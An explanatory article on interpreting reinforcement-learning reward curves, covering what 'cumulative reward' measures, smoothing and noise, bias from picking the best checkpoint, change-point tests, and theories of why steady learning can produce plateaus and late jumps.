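# Cumulative Reward Curves as Evidence of Learning in Reinforcement Learning

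## What a reward curve shows and what people claim from it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Engineers have used it to train programs that play chess and Atari games, to control simulated robots and, more recently, to make language models better at mathematics and programming.

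Researchers usually show progress with a reward curve, or learning curve, which plots some measure of reward against the amount of training. Most readers take a rising curve as a sign of learning. When the curve stays flat for a long time and then climbs steeply, many also conclude that the program found a strategy at that moment. Whether the curve supports that conclusion depends first on what the researchers chose to plot.

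### One small task

For example, a program might have to unlock a door in a room of five by five squares, with the key in one corner and the door in the opposite wall. The program starts on a random square and can move up, down, left or right. It picks up the key if it crosses the key's square. If it then reaches the door, the door opens and the program receives a reward of 1. Nothing else earns a reward. The attempt ends when the door opens or after 50 moves.

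The agent is the program that acts, and its environment is the room. A step is one move. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the agent opens the door or reaches the time limit. The agent chooses its moves by a rule called the policy, usually a neural network. The network takes the agent's square and whether it holds the key as input, and outputs a probability for each of the four moves. Because the agent draws its moves from these probabilities, the same policy can open the door in one episode and fail in the next.

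The return is the reward summed over one episode. In the room it is always 0 or 1, so the mean return over many episodes is the success rate. Many researchers also discount rewards, which makes later ones count for less. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a reward that arrives at step *i* by γ^*i*, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Setting γ to 1 gives the plain sum. The room's reward is sparse because it comes only for full success, and an agent that begins by moving at random scores zero in most episodes.

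During training, the agent plays many episodes while a learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights. A run is one complete training of one agent from its starting weights. A random-number generator, initialized with a number called the seed, determines those weights, the starting squares and the agent's random moves. Runs that differ only in their seed are repeats of one experiment, and they can turn out very differently. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare the agent to a single rat in a maze and the algorithm to the rat's subspecies. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy at one point in the run, which anyone can load and test later.

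### Two quantities called "cumulative reward"

In most of the field, "cumulative reward" means the return, which is the reward accumulated within one episode. Software uses the term the same way. In Unity's *Using TensorBoard to Observe Training*, a manual page for a toolkit that trains agents in video-game environments, the plot labelled "Cumulative Reward" shows the mean return per episode over all agents, so it falls if the agents get worse.

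The phrase can just as naturally mean a running total, the reward summed over all training so far. This behaves quite differently. If the room's agent never learns anything and opens the door in 10% of its episodes forever, the running total still climbs, to about 100 after 1,000 episodes and 6,000 after 60,000. As long as no reward is negative, the total cannot fall. Its height therefore measures how long the agent has been playing as much as how well, and only the slope carries information about learning, because the slope is the reward per episode. A straight line means no change. Learning appears as an upward bend. (Where the rewards are penalties, say −1 for every step, the total sinks whatever happens and a better agent makes it sink more slowly.)

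The Unity page adds that its cumulative reward "should increase during a successful training session". This is reasonable advice about returns, but a running total increases whenever an agent scores a point, even if the agent is untrained.

### From the record to the plot

The raw record of a run in the room is a long list with two entries per episode: the step at which the episode ended and a 0 or a 1. Suppose the agent succeeds in 10% of its first 1,000 episodes and in 60% of the next 500, with the change coming all at once. Leaving chance scatter aside, three common plots of that one list pass through these values:

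| After episode | Running total | Mean of all episodes so far | Mean of the last 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 1,050 | 130 | 12% | 35% |
| 1,100 | 160 | 15% | 60% |
| 1,500 | 400 | 27% | 60% |

The running total is two straight lines that meet at episode 1,000, the second six times as steep as the first. The lifetime mean includes the 1,000 poor episodes, so it reaches only 27% by the end and would not cross 50% until episode 5,000. This makes an agent that has succeeded in 60% of its attempts for 500 episodes look as if it is improving slowly. The 100-episode mean reaches the true rate by episode 1,100 and is the only one of the three curves in which a reader would see a jump.

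The steepness of the rise depends partly on the averaging window chosen for the plot. The agent changed between one episode and the next, but the 100-episode window spread that change over 100 episodes. A 500-episode window would spread it over the whole remainder of the run and make it look like steady improvement. A 10-episode window would put the rise in the right place, but at a 60% success rate its values would scatter by about 15 percentage points either way, and this noise would look like jumps throughout the curve.

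A reward curve can plot either training episodes or separate test episodes. Plotting training episodes requires no extra play, since the agent plays them anyway, but during training the agent usually makes some moves at random in order to explore. If the programmer has set this randomness to decrease over time, the curve can rise even though the agent's preferred moves have stayed the same. The policy also keeps changing, so a mean over recent training episodes mixes the results of many successive policies. For test episodes, the programmer pauses training and switches off exploration. Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues (2024), in *Open RL Benchmark*, consider this the more precise measure. According to Patterson and colleagues, training episodes measure how much reward the agent collects while it learns, whereas test episodes measure how well its current policy would do if learning stopped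 now.

Curves based on test episodes can still be averaged in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) averages 256 test episodes at every plotted point for FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the agent slips at random, because a single episode is noisy. *Agentick* (2026), a collection of decision-making tasks, uses one test episode per point and then smooths the learning curves with a mean over the last 31 points. This smoothing also reduces noise, but it combines results from 31 stages of learning instead of repeated trials at one stage, which makes it harder to see when performance changed.

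The horizontal axis can count episodes, steps, video game frames or training updates, and these need not grow in proportion to one another. If a successful episode in the room takes 20 steps and a failed one takes all 50, the first 1,000 episodes use 47,000 steps and the last 500 use only 16,000. The flat part of the curve then fills two thirds of a plot drawn in episodes and three quarters of a plot drawn in steps. If a game repeats each chosen action for four frames, three million steps are twelve million frames. When many copies of the environment run in parallel, the count is often the total across all copies, so three million steps across 1,000 copies means 3,000 steps in each.

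Plotting returns against steps can make a single long episode take up a long stretch of the curve. In an example by Patterson and colleagues, reaching the goal of a maze earns 1, discounted by 0.99 per step, and the plot shows, at every step, the return of the episode that step belongs to. The curve starts just below 0.2, because the agent happened to reach the goal early, and then stays at zero for a long time. That flat stretch is one episode, which lasted so long that discounting reduced its final reward to almost nothing.

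On a logarithmic horizontal axis, episodes 1 to 10 take up as much width as episodes 1,000 to 10,000. The last 500 episodes of the worked example fill a third of a linear axis but less than 6% of a logarithmic one that starts at episode 1, so any late rise looks steeper on the logarithmic axis. On a logarithmic vertical axis, a rise from 0.1% to 1% success takes up the same height as a rise from 10% to 100%. This can reveal early progress that is hard to see at the bottom of a linear axis, but a success rate of exactly zero cannot be plotted.

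A plot can show one run or the mean of several, and the mean may not look like any of the individual runs. It can also show the best score so far instead of the current one. That curve never falls, even if the best score was lucky and the agent never matches it again.

### Plateau, late jump and onset time

A plateau is a stretch of training in which the plotted reward shows no clear change. A late jump is a rise in the plotted reward that follows a plateau and is short compared with it. In the worked example, the 100-episode mean has both, while the lifetime mean has a plateau but no late jump, because it rises gradually and is still rising when the run ends.

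Readers need a shared rule to agree on whether a curve shows "no clear change". *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (2026) uses one to decide when a simulated four-legged robot should move on to its next behaviour. The rule compares the mean return in two successive windows of 50,000 episodes. Among other conditions, the two means must lie within 5% of each other and no more than one standard deviation apart. The result depends heavily on the window size. At a 10% success rate, the 5% condition allows a difference of half a percentage point, and two windows of only 100 episodes would meet it just one time in ten or so, even if the agent never changed.

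*Evidence of an Emergent "Self"* needs a rule for identifying plateaus during training, and such a rule cannot distinguish a pause in learning from its end. *Ray Interference* (2019) uses "plateau" only for a pause, where the learning curve slows down and later speeds up again. Under that definition, a plateau can be identified only after the curve has sped up.

The onset time is the step at which a run first meets a stated criterion for having made the jump. The obvious criterion is a threshold, such as 50% success. Patterson and colleagues point out that an agent may cross a threshold by luck long before it has learned anything sensible, and suggest asking for, say, three consecutive measurements above it, while admitting that there is nothing special about three. A different approach looks for the sharpest upward bend. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), which concerns the training of language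 models, takes the time *t* at which

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

is largest, where *f* is the plotted quantity and Δ a fixed distance: the gain over the next stretch minus the gain over the last one. On the 100-episode mean of the worked example, with Δ set to 100 episodes, this gives episode 1,000. A 50% threshold on the same curve gives about episode 1,080, and on the lifetime mean, as noted, 5,000. So one event gets three dates. The bend formula also has a weakness that a threshold lacks, which is that every curve has a sharpest bend somewhere. It will return an onset time for a run in which nothing happened.

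### Five claims in one sentence

An older manual page, Unity's *Training with Proximal Policy Optimization*, warns users that on complex tasks the reward may not rise markedly until "millions of steps" into training. A user whose reward curve has been flat for two million steps therefore has a reason to keep waiting, and when the curve finally rises, it is natural to write that "a pattern emerged after three million steps". In the room, with its limit of 50 steps per episode, that would be after at least 60,000 episodes. The quoted statement contains five separate claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the next.

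1. The plotted reward rose. The plot itself can settle this, provided its maker states what the vertical axis measures, what the horizontal axis counts and how wide the smoothing window is. For a running total the claim is close to empty, and what has to rise is the slope. The date needs a stated criterion too, and it can be no finer than the spacing between measurements.

2. The rise exceeds noise. Even an unchanged policy scores differently from one batch of test episodes to the next, a difference known as evaluation noise. The evidence for a real rise is a set of test episodes from a checkpoint before it and another from a checkpoint after it, with the number of episodes given. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, works out the margins for success rates near one half: about 16 percentage points either way with 36 test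 questions, and 4.4 with 500. Going from 10% to 60% would stand out in either case. Going from 50% to 58% would be invisible with the small test.

3. Behaviour changed. Reward can rise while the policy stays exactly as it was, for instance because the programmer raised the time limit from 50 steps to 200 and gave a wandering agent more time to wander into success. Evidence of changed behaviour has to come from what the agent does: recordings of episodes, or counts such as how often it reaches the key, and how soon. Patterson and colleagues recommend measures of this kind, among them a tally of the states an agent visits, for most experiments.

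4. The new behaviour is the named strategy. Say the writer's "pattern" is that the agent fetches the key and then heads for the door. An agent that tours the whole room along the walls also passes over the key and then the door, and if the tour fits into 50 steps it earns the same return. Telling the two apart takes a situation in which they act differently. One could put the key in the agent's possession at the start: an agent that fetches the key because it needs one should now go straight to the door, while the touring agent will make its round as before. The word "emerged" implies in addition that the strategy was missing earlier, so checkpoints from before the three-millionth step have to take the same test and fail it.

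5. The training caused it and would do so again. A single run, however well documented, establishes that the thing happened once. Whether it would happen again is a matter for repeats with new seeds, including a count of the runs in which the strategy never appeared. Cause needs a comparison as well, such as runs in which the reward no longer depends on opening the door and everything else stays the same. If the agents in those runs take up the key-then-door routine just as often, the reward did not teach it to them.

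## Plateaus and jumps that chance alone produces

The reward curve of an agent that learns nothing can still have long flat stretches, steep rises and slow waves. We can use probability theory to calculate how large these are and how often they occur. If an agent that isn't learning would often produce a particular rise, that rise is weak evidence of learning, however striking it looks.

### Waiting for the first success

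In a much larger version of the room with the key and the door, an agent moving at random might open the door in only one episode out of a million. If every episode succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that the first *n* episodes all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.000001, about 37% of runs therefore have no success in their first million episodes, even though the agents in them are no worse than the rest.

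The wait for the first success follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/*p*, here a million episodes. The middle 90% of waits fall between about 51,000 and 3 million episodes. If two identical agents train side by side, there is a 50% chance that one will wait at least three times as long as the other. The distribution is memoryless, so an agent that has already failed a million times still has, on average, another million episodes to go.

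The onset time of a single run is therefore weak evidence of how hard the task is. Suppose the first success comes after 60,000 episodes. The 95% confidence interval for the mean wait then runs from 16,000 to 2.4 million episodes.

With sparse reward, the wait for a first success can easily produce a plateau followed by a late jump. Every return is zero until that success, so an algorithm that learns only from reward has almost nothing to learn from, and its chance of success, *p*, stays roughly the same. After the first success, it can reinforce the moves that led there, so the jump reflects real learning even though its timing was due to chance.

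Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a case. Their simulated agents had to find an invisible target in the corner of a square maze. The only reward was 1, for reaching the target, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps. A shortcut was open in some episodes, at a frequency the researchers set separately for each agent. The curves show mean episode length, so they begin near 200, when agents constantly fail, and later drop steeply. According to Liu and Borisyuk, the unproductive period at the start has a random length, which does not affect how learning proceeds afterwards.

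They therefore trained each agent for six million steps after its mean episode length first fell below 180 steps. Agents that met the open shortcut in at least 30% of their training episodes ended up using it nearly every time, while those that met it in 10% used it about half the time. To show that the wait before the threshold doesn't affect later learning, they plotted example curves before and after aligning them at the threshold. This evidence is suggestive, though any curves aligned at a threshold will agree at that point. Luck also doesn't fully explain the differences in waiting time between groups, because an open shortcut makes the target easier to find by accident, and agents that met it more often typically waited less.

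Patterson and colleagues suggest that a curve that has been flat for many steps shows the agent's final performance, and that a longer run can check whether it has levelled off. This check works poorly before the agent's first success, because the extra training has to be long compared with 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance of success in each episode. It takes about 3/*p* more episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a success.

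This assumes that one success is enough to start the learning. If the agent instead needs ten successes before its behaviour changes, some of the luck averages out, and the middle 90% of onset times range from about 5.4 million to 15.7 million episodes, a factor of 3 instead of 58.

### What zero successes rule out

A plotted zero means that all *n* test episodes failed. A policy with success rate *p* produces that result with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So zero successes in *n* episodes rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the same rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

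If a checkpoint fails all 100 of its test episodes, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%. An agent that succeeds in 1% of episodes would score zero on such a test more than a third of the time. With 1,000 failed episodes, this upper limit falls to 0.3%, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million episodes. While the success rate is below the limit, the curve can look the same whether or not the agent is improving.

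Pooling test results across checkpoints gives a tighter bound on their average success rate. If 50 checkpoints each fail all of their 100 test episodes, for 5,000 failures in total, their average success rate is probably below 0.06%, but the rate for any one checkpoint could still be near 3%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to using such upper limits merely to be cautious. They take a Bayesian approach, which starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates, and updates it on the data. Priors meant to express ignorance can give different limits. The 95% limit is near 3/*n* with a uniform prior and near 1.9/*n* with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice. Winkler and colleagues recommend building the prior from all the available information. Researchers can often get plenty of it for simulated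 agents by running the untrained policy for a few million episodes and counting how often the event occurs.

### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

Once an agent succeeds some of the time, evaluation noise can also produce jumps. If a policy has success rate *p* and is tested on *N* independent episodes, its score typically differs from *p* by roughly the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). At a 50% success rate and 200 test episodes, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points.

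A jump is the difference between two noisy scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that comparing two separately tested language models multiplies the standard error by √2. The same factor gives a standard error of 5 points here. An unchanged policy will then appear to rise by 7 points or more between neighbouring checkpoints in about 8% of comparisons. A curve with 100 checkpoints contains 99 such comparisons, so about eight of these rises should appear even if the agent never changes.

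If the researcher chose the two checkpoints before looking at the curve, chance alone would produce a rise of a little over 8 points only 5% of the time. If a reader instead picks out the steepest rise on the whole curve, the 5% threshold is about 16 points. Running more test episodes lowers both thresholds. A researcher needs about 800 test episodes per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 7-point rise between two checkpoints chosen in advance.

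A cheaper improvement is to test both checkpoints on the same episodes, with the same starting squares. An easy set of starts then helps both scores, and much of its effect cancels in the difference:

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

The more often two checkpoints succeed and fail on the same episodes, the larger the covariance and the smaller the noise in the difference between their scores. Wang found that for pairs of language models, the standard error of this difference is usually close to that of a single score, rather than √2 times as large. If the same were true in the room, a 7-point rise would occur by chance about 2 times in 100 instead of 8.

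But reusing test episodes can hide another source of error. If a policy makes no random moves and plays the same 200 episodes at every checkpoint, its curve is flat as long as the policy does not change, even though a different 200 episodes might have given a different score. Wang calls training curves invalid in theory because they leave out the noise from the choice of questions. In practice that noise can be small. In Wang's comparison of two training runs on 500 programming tasks, it was about a sixth of the noise from the models' varying answers. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the two runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

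The outcomes of test episodes can also be correlated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives separate formulas for questions that come in related groups, or clusters. If 200 test episodes come from only 20 room layouts, with ten episodes each, and outcomes within a layout have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error grows from 3.5 points to 5.9. In real training, the policy also changes a little between checkpoints. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's scores on a science test ranged over 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints.

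### The best score so far

Researchers often save the checkpoint with the best test score and report that score. That score is too high on average because picking the maximum favours checkpoints that were lucky in their test episodes. If 100 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50% and each plays 200 test episodes, the best score will average about 59%. With ten checkpoints, it will average about 5 points too high, and with a thousand, between 11 and 12 points too high.

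Plotting the best score so far makes this bias look like progress. If the policy never changes, the *k*-th checkpoint has a 1/*k* chance of beating all the earlier ones, ignoring ties, because each of the *k* is equally likely to be the best. The curve therefore rises often at first, and later jumps are separated by longer and longer plateaus. For one in ten such agents, the curve is flat from the 10th checkpoint to the 50th and then rises again by the 100th. With 200 test episodes, these late rises average only about two points, so a late rise of 20 points would still need another explanation.

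*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the excess. It deals with systems that repeatedly try out several changes and keep the one that scores best. When the selection uses a fresh test set, the best of *K* measured gains overstates its true gain on average by

(1 − *h*²) σ κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, *h*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws, about 2.5 for *K* = 100. The same formula works for checkpoints. If they are all equally good, *h*² is 0 and σ is the 3.5 points of evaluation noise, which gives the 9 points above. If real progress makes the checkpoints differ by as much as the noise does, *h*² is one half and σ rises to 5 points, which reduces the excess to about 6 points.

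The same paper considers a rule that accepts any change with a positive measured gain. A change that makes the system worse by one standard error of the measurement passes only 16% of the time. When it does pass, its measured effect is too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about half a standard error.

This affects published comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) notes that the reported scores for the CURL method were the maximum over ten evaluations during training. Those for another method, SUNRISE, were the maximum over eight settings of the algorithm, separately for each game. In that study, scoring DER, a competing method, in the same way removed much of SUNRISE's advantage. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of Atari-playing agents, notes that a maximum can be especially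 misleading when some agents' scores vary much more than others'. An erratic agent gets more very high scores than a steady one with the same average.

It is hard to tell how much of a high peak is luck. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a set of household tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, tests each checkpoint on 100 episodes and compares the best of about 20 checkpoints with the mean of the last five. The gap averages 5.5 points for one training method and 13.6 for another. If all 20 checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would put the best score about 9 points above the true success rate when that rate is 50%, and between 5 and 6 points above it when the rate is 90%. Gaps of this size could therefore be mostly luck, but some were not. On the dishwasher-closing task, the second method's runs peaked at 97% on average and ended at 27%, a genuine collapse. *BiGym 2.0* reports the last-five mean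 because the choice of checkpoints is fixed in advance.

Small tests can also put checkpoints in the wrong order. Verma warns that small tests produce "a clean-looking ranking that is mostly luck" and recommends at least 500 test questions for choosing a checkpoint. For example, if one checkpoint truly succeeds 50% of the time and another 55%, the worse one scores higher about three times in ten when each takes a separate 36-question test. With 500 questions each, this happens about one time in twenty.

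### Running totals and smoothed curves

Suppose the room's agent receives +1 for opening the door and −1 for failing, and always has a 50% chance of opening it in each episode. Its rewards average zero, and its running total is a random walk. The total drifts because each new reward is added to all the earlier ones, and later rewards don't tend to cancel earlier ones. After 10,000 episodes, it is typically about 100 away from zero. Half of such totals never reach zero in the second half of the run, and about four in ten spend at least 90% of the run on one side of it. When plotted, many look as if the agent is steadily getting better or worse.

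With the usual rewards of 0 and 1, this drift is hard to see. An agent that succeeds in 10% of 60,000 episodes ends with a total of about 6,000, give or take 73, and the plot looks like a straight line. Subtracting that line makes the drift visible. Pollock's *Cycles, Syllogisms and Semantics* recounts that when economists subtracted a fitted trend from random walks, they found large cycles whose length matched that of the record, however long it was.

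Smoothing also makes waves out of noise, which statisticians call the Slutzky-Yule effect. In *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, Slutzky (1937) took the last digits of numbers drawn in a Soviet state lottery and added them up ten at a time, moving along one digit each time. The digits were unrelated, but neighbouring sums shared nine of their ten digits and so had a correlation of 0.9. The sums moved in waves, and Slutzky plotted some of them next to an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877 to show the resemblance. In a series that Slutzky summed twice, a regular pattern of waves lasted for several cycles and then gave way to another, sometimes gradually and sometimes "more or less abruptly".

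The 100-episode mean in a reward plot is the same kind of average. For an agent with a constant 50% success rate, it has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A run of 10,000 episodes contains 100 non-overlapping windows, and the highest and lowest of their means are about 25 percentage points apart on average. Because the plotted window moves one episode at a time, the curve moves gradually between these values, and a chance rise can look like a short period of learning.

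Pollock argues that this kind of smoothing does not create waves, because random noise already contains fluctuations of every length, and a moving average removes the fast ones and keeps the slow ones. This is correct, but it matters little when reading a reward curve, since the remaining waves are still no sign of learning. Some other calculations do amplify waves. The economist Simon Kuznets took five-point means and then the differences between means ten years apart. Pollock shows that this more than triples the size of cycles of about 20 years, which led Kuznets to find long economic cycles that were products of the method.

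The bend formula for onset times has the same weakness. With stretches of Δ episodes, it makes fluctuations that repeat every 2Δ episodes up to four times larger. In the worked example, its value was 50 points when the true success rate jumped from 10% to 60%. For an agent with a constant 50% success rate, the value has a standard deviation of 12 points when Δ and the averaging window are both 100 episodes. Checking it at every 100th episode of a 10,000-episode run would give about two values above 25 points by chance.

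A simple way to check whether a rise is due to chance is to redraw the curve with a wider averaging window. Making the window four times as long halves the typical size of random fluctuations, while a lasting rise keeps its full height but is spread over more episodes.

The lifetime mean uses the widest possible window. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) studies a simple program that memorises labelled examples and makes mistakes only on new ones. The program's total number of errors behaves like a random walk with drift, so its average error over time also wanders somewhat. Hutter still recommends the time average for most slow learning problems, because its noise becomes small compared with its value and a single run then gives a stable curve. However, the program has no policy that could suddenly change, so this recommendation does not apply to estimating when a jump occurred.

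### Testing for a change point

A change-point test estimates how often a record with no real change would look at least as uneven as the observed one. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the success rate stayed the same throughout. A common version starts from the individual episode results *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and their overall mean *x̄*. It adds up the deviations from that mean, episode by episode:

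*S*ₖ = (*x*₁ − *x̄*) + (*x*₂ − *x̄*) + … + (*x*ₖ − *x̄*)

This sum always ends at zero, and if the success rate never changed, it fluctuates around zero until then. If the success rate rose, the early results are mostly below the overall mean and the later ones mostly above it, so the sum falls until the change and then rises back to zero. The test divides the sum's largest distance from zero by σ√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. For a long record of independent episodes with no change, this ratio exceeds 1.36 only 5% of the time.

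In the worked example, the agent succeeded in 100 of its first 1,000 episodes and 300 of the next 500. The overall mean is 26.7%, so the sum of deviations from the mean is 100 − 267 = −167 at episode 1,000. Dividing its absolute value by σ√*n*, which is about 17, gives a ratio of nearly 10, too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

The threshold of 1.36 already allows for the fact that the test searches the whole record. A researcher who chose one split in advance could compare the success rates before and after it and call a difference of 1.96 standard errors significant, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the researcher instead tried every split except those in the first and last 15% of the record, and reported the most significant one, the same rule would find a change in about 40% of agents that had not changed. Keeping the risk at 5% would then require a threshold of about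 3 standard errors.

The null hypothesis must also allow for correlated data. Slutzky criticised an earlier test for hidden cycles because it assumed independent observations, so a correlated series could pass it by chance. Running a change-point test on the smoothed curve makes the same mistake. Neighbouring values of a 100-episode mean share 99 episodes, and a test that treats them as independent gives a ratio about ten times too large and would find a jump in almost every run. The test should use the raw results instead.

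Raw results can be correlated too, because the policy may drift up and down during training without lasting improvement. If each checkpoint's score has a correlation of 0.9 with the next, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further checkpoint, 100 checkpoints estimate the mean about as precisely as five independent ones. One remedy is to cut the record into blocks longer than the correlation lasts, shuffle the blocks many times and run the full search on each shuffled version. The original ratio is significant if it is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. This accounts for the search and, approximately, for the correlation, but a short record may not have enough blocks.

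Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that a constant success rate, with the assumed amount of correlation, explains the record poorly. The change may still have been gradual. If the success rate had risen in a straight line from 10% to 60% over the 1,500 episodes, the ratio would be about 5, which is still a clear rejection. The test would place the change near episode 750, even though the rate rose no faster there than elsewhere. The policy may not have changed at all, since a longer time limit introduced halfway through the run could also lead to a rejection.

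## Why steady learning can look flat and then jump

An agent can improve with every training update, without any luck, and its reward curve can still show a plateau followed by a late jump. Several theories describe how this can happen, but most are calculations for policies much smaller than those researchers usually train, so their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions.

### A policy with one parameter

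Suppose an agent makes one decision per episode. The right action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong action earns nothing. The policy has a single parameter θ and chooses the right action with probability

*J* = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

which is also the agent's success rate. A policy-gradient algorithm changes θ in the direction that raises the expected return. After a success it raises θ in proportion to 1 − *J*, and after a failure it leaves θ alone. Successes come with probability *J*, so on average θ grows at the rate *J*(1 − *J*). "Exact" policy gradient uses this average directly, as if every update rested on infinitely many episodes, which removes all luck.

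A small change in θ changes the success rate by *J*(1 − *J*) times as much, so the same factor enters twice:

*J*′ = *J*²(1 − *J*)²

Here *J*′ is the growth of the success rate per unit of training time, and one time unit is a fixed number of small training updates. Integrating the equation gives the time between any two success rates as the difference between two values of

*F*(*J*) = 2 ln(*J* / (1 − *J*)) + 1/(1 − *J*) − 1/*J*

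For an agent that starts at 0.1%, this gives the following times:

| Success rate | Time reached |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.2% | 501 |
| 1% | 905 |
| 10% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1,013 |
| 90% | 1,026 |
| 99% | 1,121 |

The agent takes about 1,013 time units to raise its success rate from 0.1% to 50%. It spends about half of that time going from 0.1% to 0.2%, and only 13 units going from 10% to 50%. On an ordinary plot, the curve is flat and then almost vertical.

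Yet nothing special happens at time 1,000. While *J* is small, the average number of attempts per success, 1/*J*, falls by about one per time unit. Going from 1,000 attempts to 900 raises the success rate from 0.10% to 0.11%. Going from 110 to 10 takes about as long but raises it from 0.9% to 10%. A plot of 1/*J* would be close to a straight line, but a researcher could hardly draw it from ordinary test scores, because 200 test episodes would contain on average only 0.2 successes at the start and 2 at time 905.

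A starting rate of 0.1% is artificial when the agent chooses between only two actions. *Ray Interference* argues that low starting rates are more plausible when the agent has one action for every skill it might try, and only one of those actions is right.

The length of the plateau also depends on the algorithm. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies language models trained on problems whose answers a program can check. Their success rate *J* grows in proportion to *J*(1 − *J*)ω(*J*), where ω(*J*) is the weight the algorithm gives to problems with that success rate. If the weight is constant, going from 0.1% to 50% takes 6.9 time units, of which going from 10% to 50% takes 2.2. This curve still bends upward, but few readers would call the early part a plateau.

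That calculation measures time in training updates. According to the same paper, when successes are rare, the model needs about 1/*J* attempts to find one, so the same progress takes more attempts early on. If the horizontal axis counts attempts instead, the growth rate is multiplied by another factor of *J* and the plateau returns. The climb from 0.1% to 50% then takes about 1,005 units, of which the last stretch takes 10.

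### Two tasks that share a parameter

The one-parameter policy plateaus at the bottom of the curve. *Ray Interference* explains how a plateau can also form halfway up, after the agent has learned part of its task.

The paper's smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a different right action in each. One can picture two rooms, with the door on the left in room 1 and on the right in room 2. The policy has one parameter for each room and a third, θ₃, for a general preference for going left. Writing σ(*x*) for 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), the two success rates are

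*J*₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃) and *J*₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃)

Raising θ₃ helps in room 1 and does harm in room 2. The gradient of each success rate, which lists how strongly it responds to each parameter, is

∇*J*₁ = *J*₁(1 − *J*₁) · (1, 0, 1)

∇*J*₂ = *J*₂(1 − *J*₂) · (0, 1, −1)

The paper measures interference by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A value of 1 means that the gradients point in the same direction, 0 means that learning in one room does not affect the other, and a negative value means that learning in one room undoes learning in the other. Here the vectors in brackets have a dot product of −1 and a length of √2 each, so the cosine is −1/2, whatever the agent has learned so far.

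With *a* = *J*₁(1 − *J*₁) and *b* = *J*₂(1 − *J*₂), exact policy gradient on the sum of the two success rates gives

*J*₁′ = 2*a*² − *ab*

*J*₂′ = 2*b*² − *ab*

Whenever *b* is more than twice *a*, the agent's improvement in room 2 makes it worse in room 1. While both success rates are low, this happens if the agent is roughly twice as good in room 2 as in room 1.

Suppose the agent's success rate starts at 5% in room 1 and 15% in room 2. In a numerical solution of the equations, the rate in room 2 passes 50% after 5 time units and reaches 90% after 12. Meanwhile, the rate in room 1 falls to about 0.7% and does not reach 50% until about time 185. The mean of the two rates rises quickly from 10% to nearly 50%, stays between 49% and 52% for well over 100 time units, and then jumps. If the agent had started at 10% in both rooms, it would have reached 50% in both after 13 time units.

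A saddle point causes the long pause. Learning stops at four combinations of success rates, the corners where each rate is exactly 0 or 1. The corner where the agent always succeeds in both rooms is stable, and the corner where it always fails in both is unstable. The other two corners, where it always succeeds in one room and always fails in the other, are saddle points, which attract the agent from some directions and repel it in others. When an agent passes close to a saddle point, its learning slows down and later speeds up again.

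Progress in such a pause is slowest near the point where the two success rates add up to 1. There the sum grows at the rate

2*J*₁²(1 − *J*₁)²

If the weaker room is at 1%, the rate is about 0.0002 per time unit. At 50%, it would be 0.125, more than 600 times as high. A pause occurs only if the weaker room is below about 37% at this point.

Such pauses are common in the example. *Ray Interference* calculates that if agents start close to zero, with all directions equally likely, 59% begin in a region where performance in one room gets worse. Among simulated agents whose two success rates initially added up to 0.2, half reached a plateau flat enough to make learning ten times slower than necessary. With eight situations and eight actions, the curves passed through several plateaus, each taking exponentially longer to overcome than the one before.

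This explanation requires both interference, which disappears if the rooms share no parameters, and an agent that collects little reward to learn from when its success rate is low. Supervised training removes the second condition because a teacher shows the agent the right action every time. In the one-parameter policy, θ then grows at the rate 1 − *J* instead of *J*(1 − *J*), and the success rate climbs from 0.1% to 50% in 8 time units instead of 1,013.

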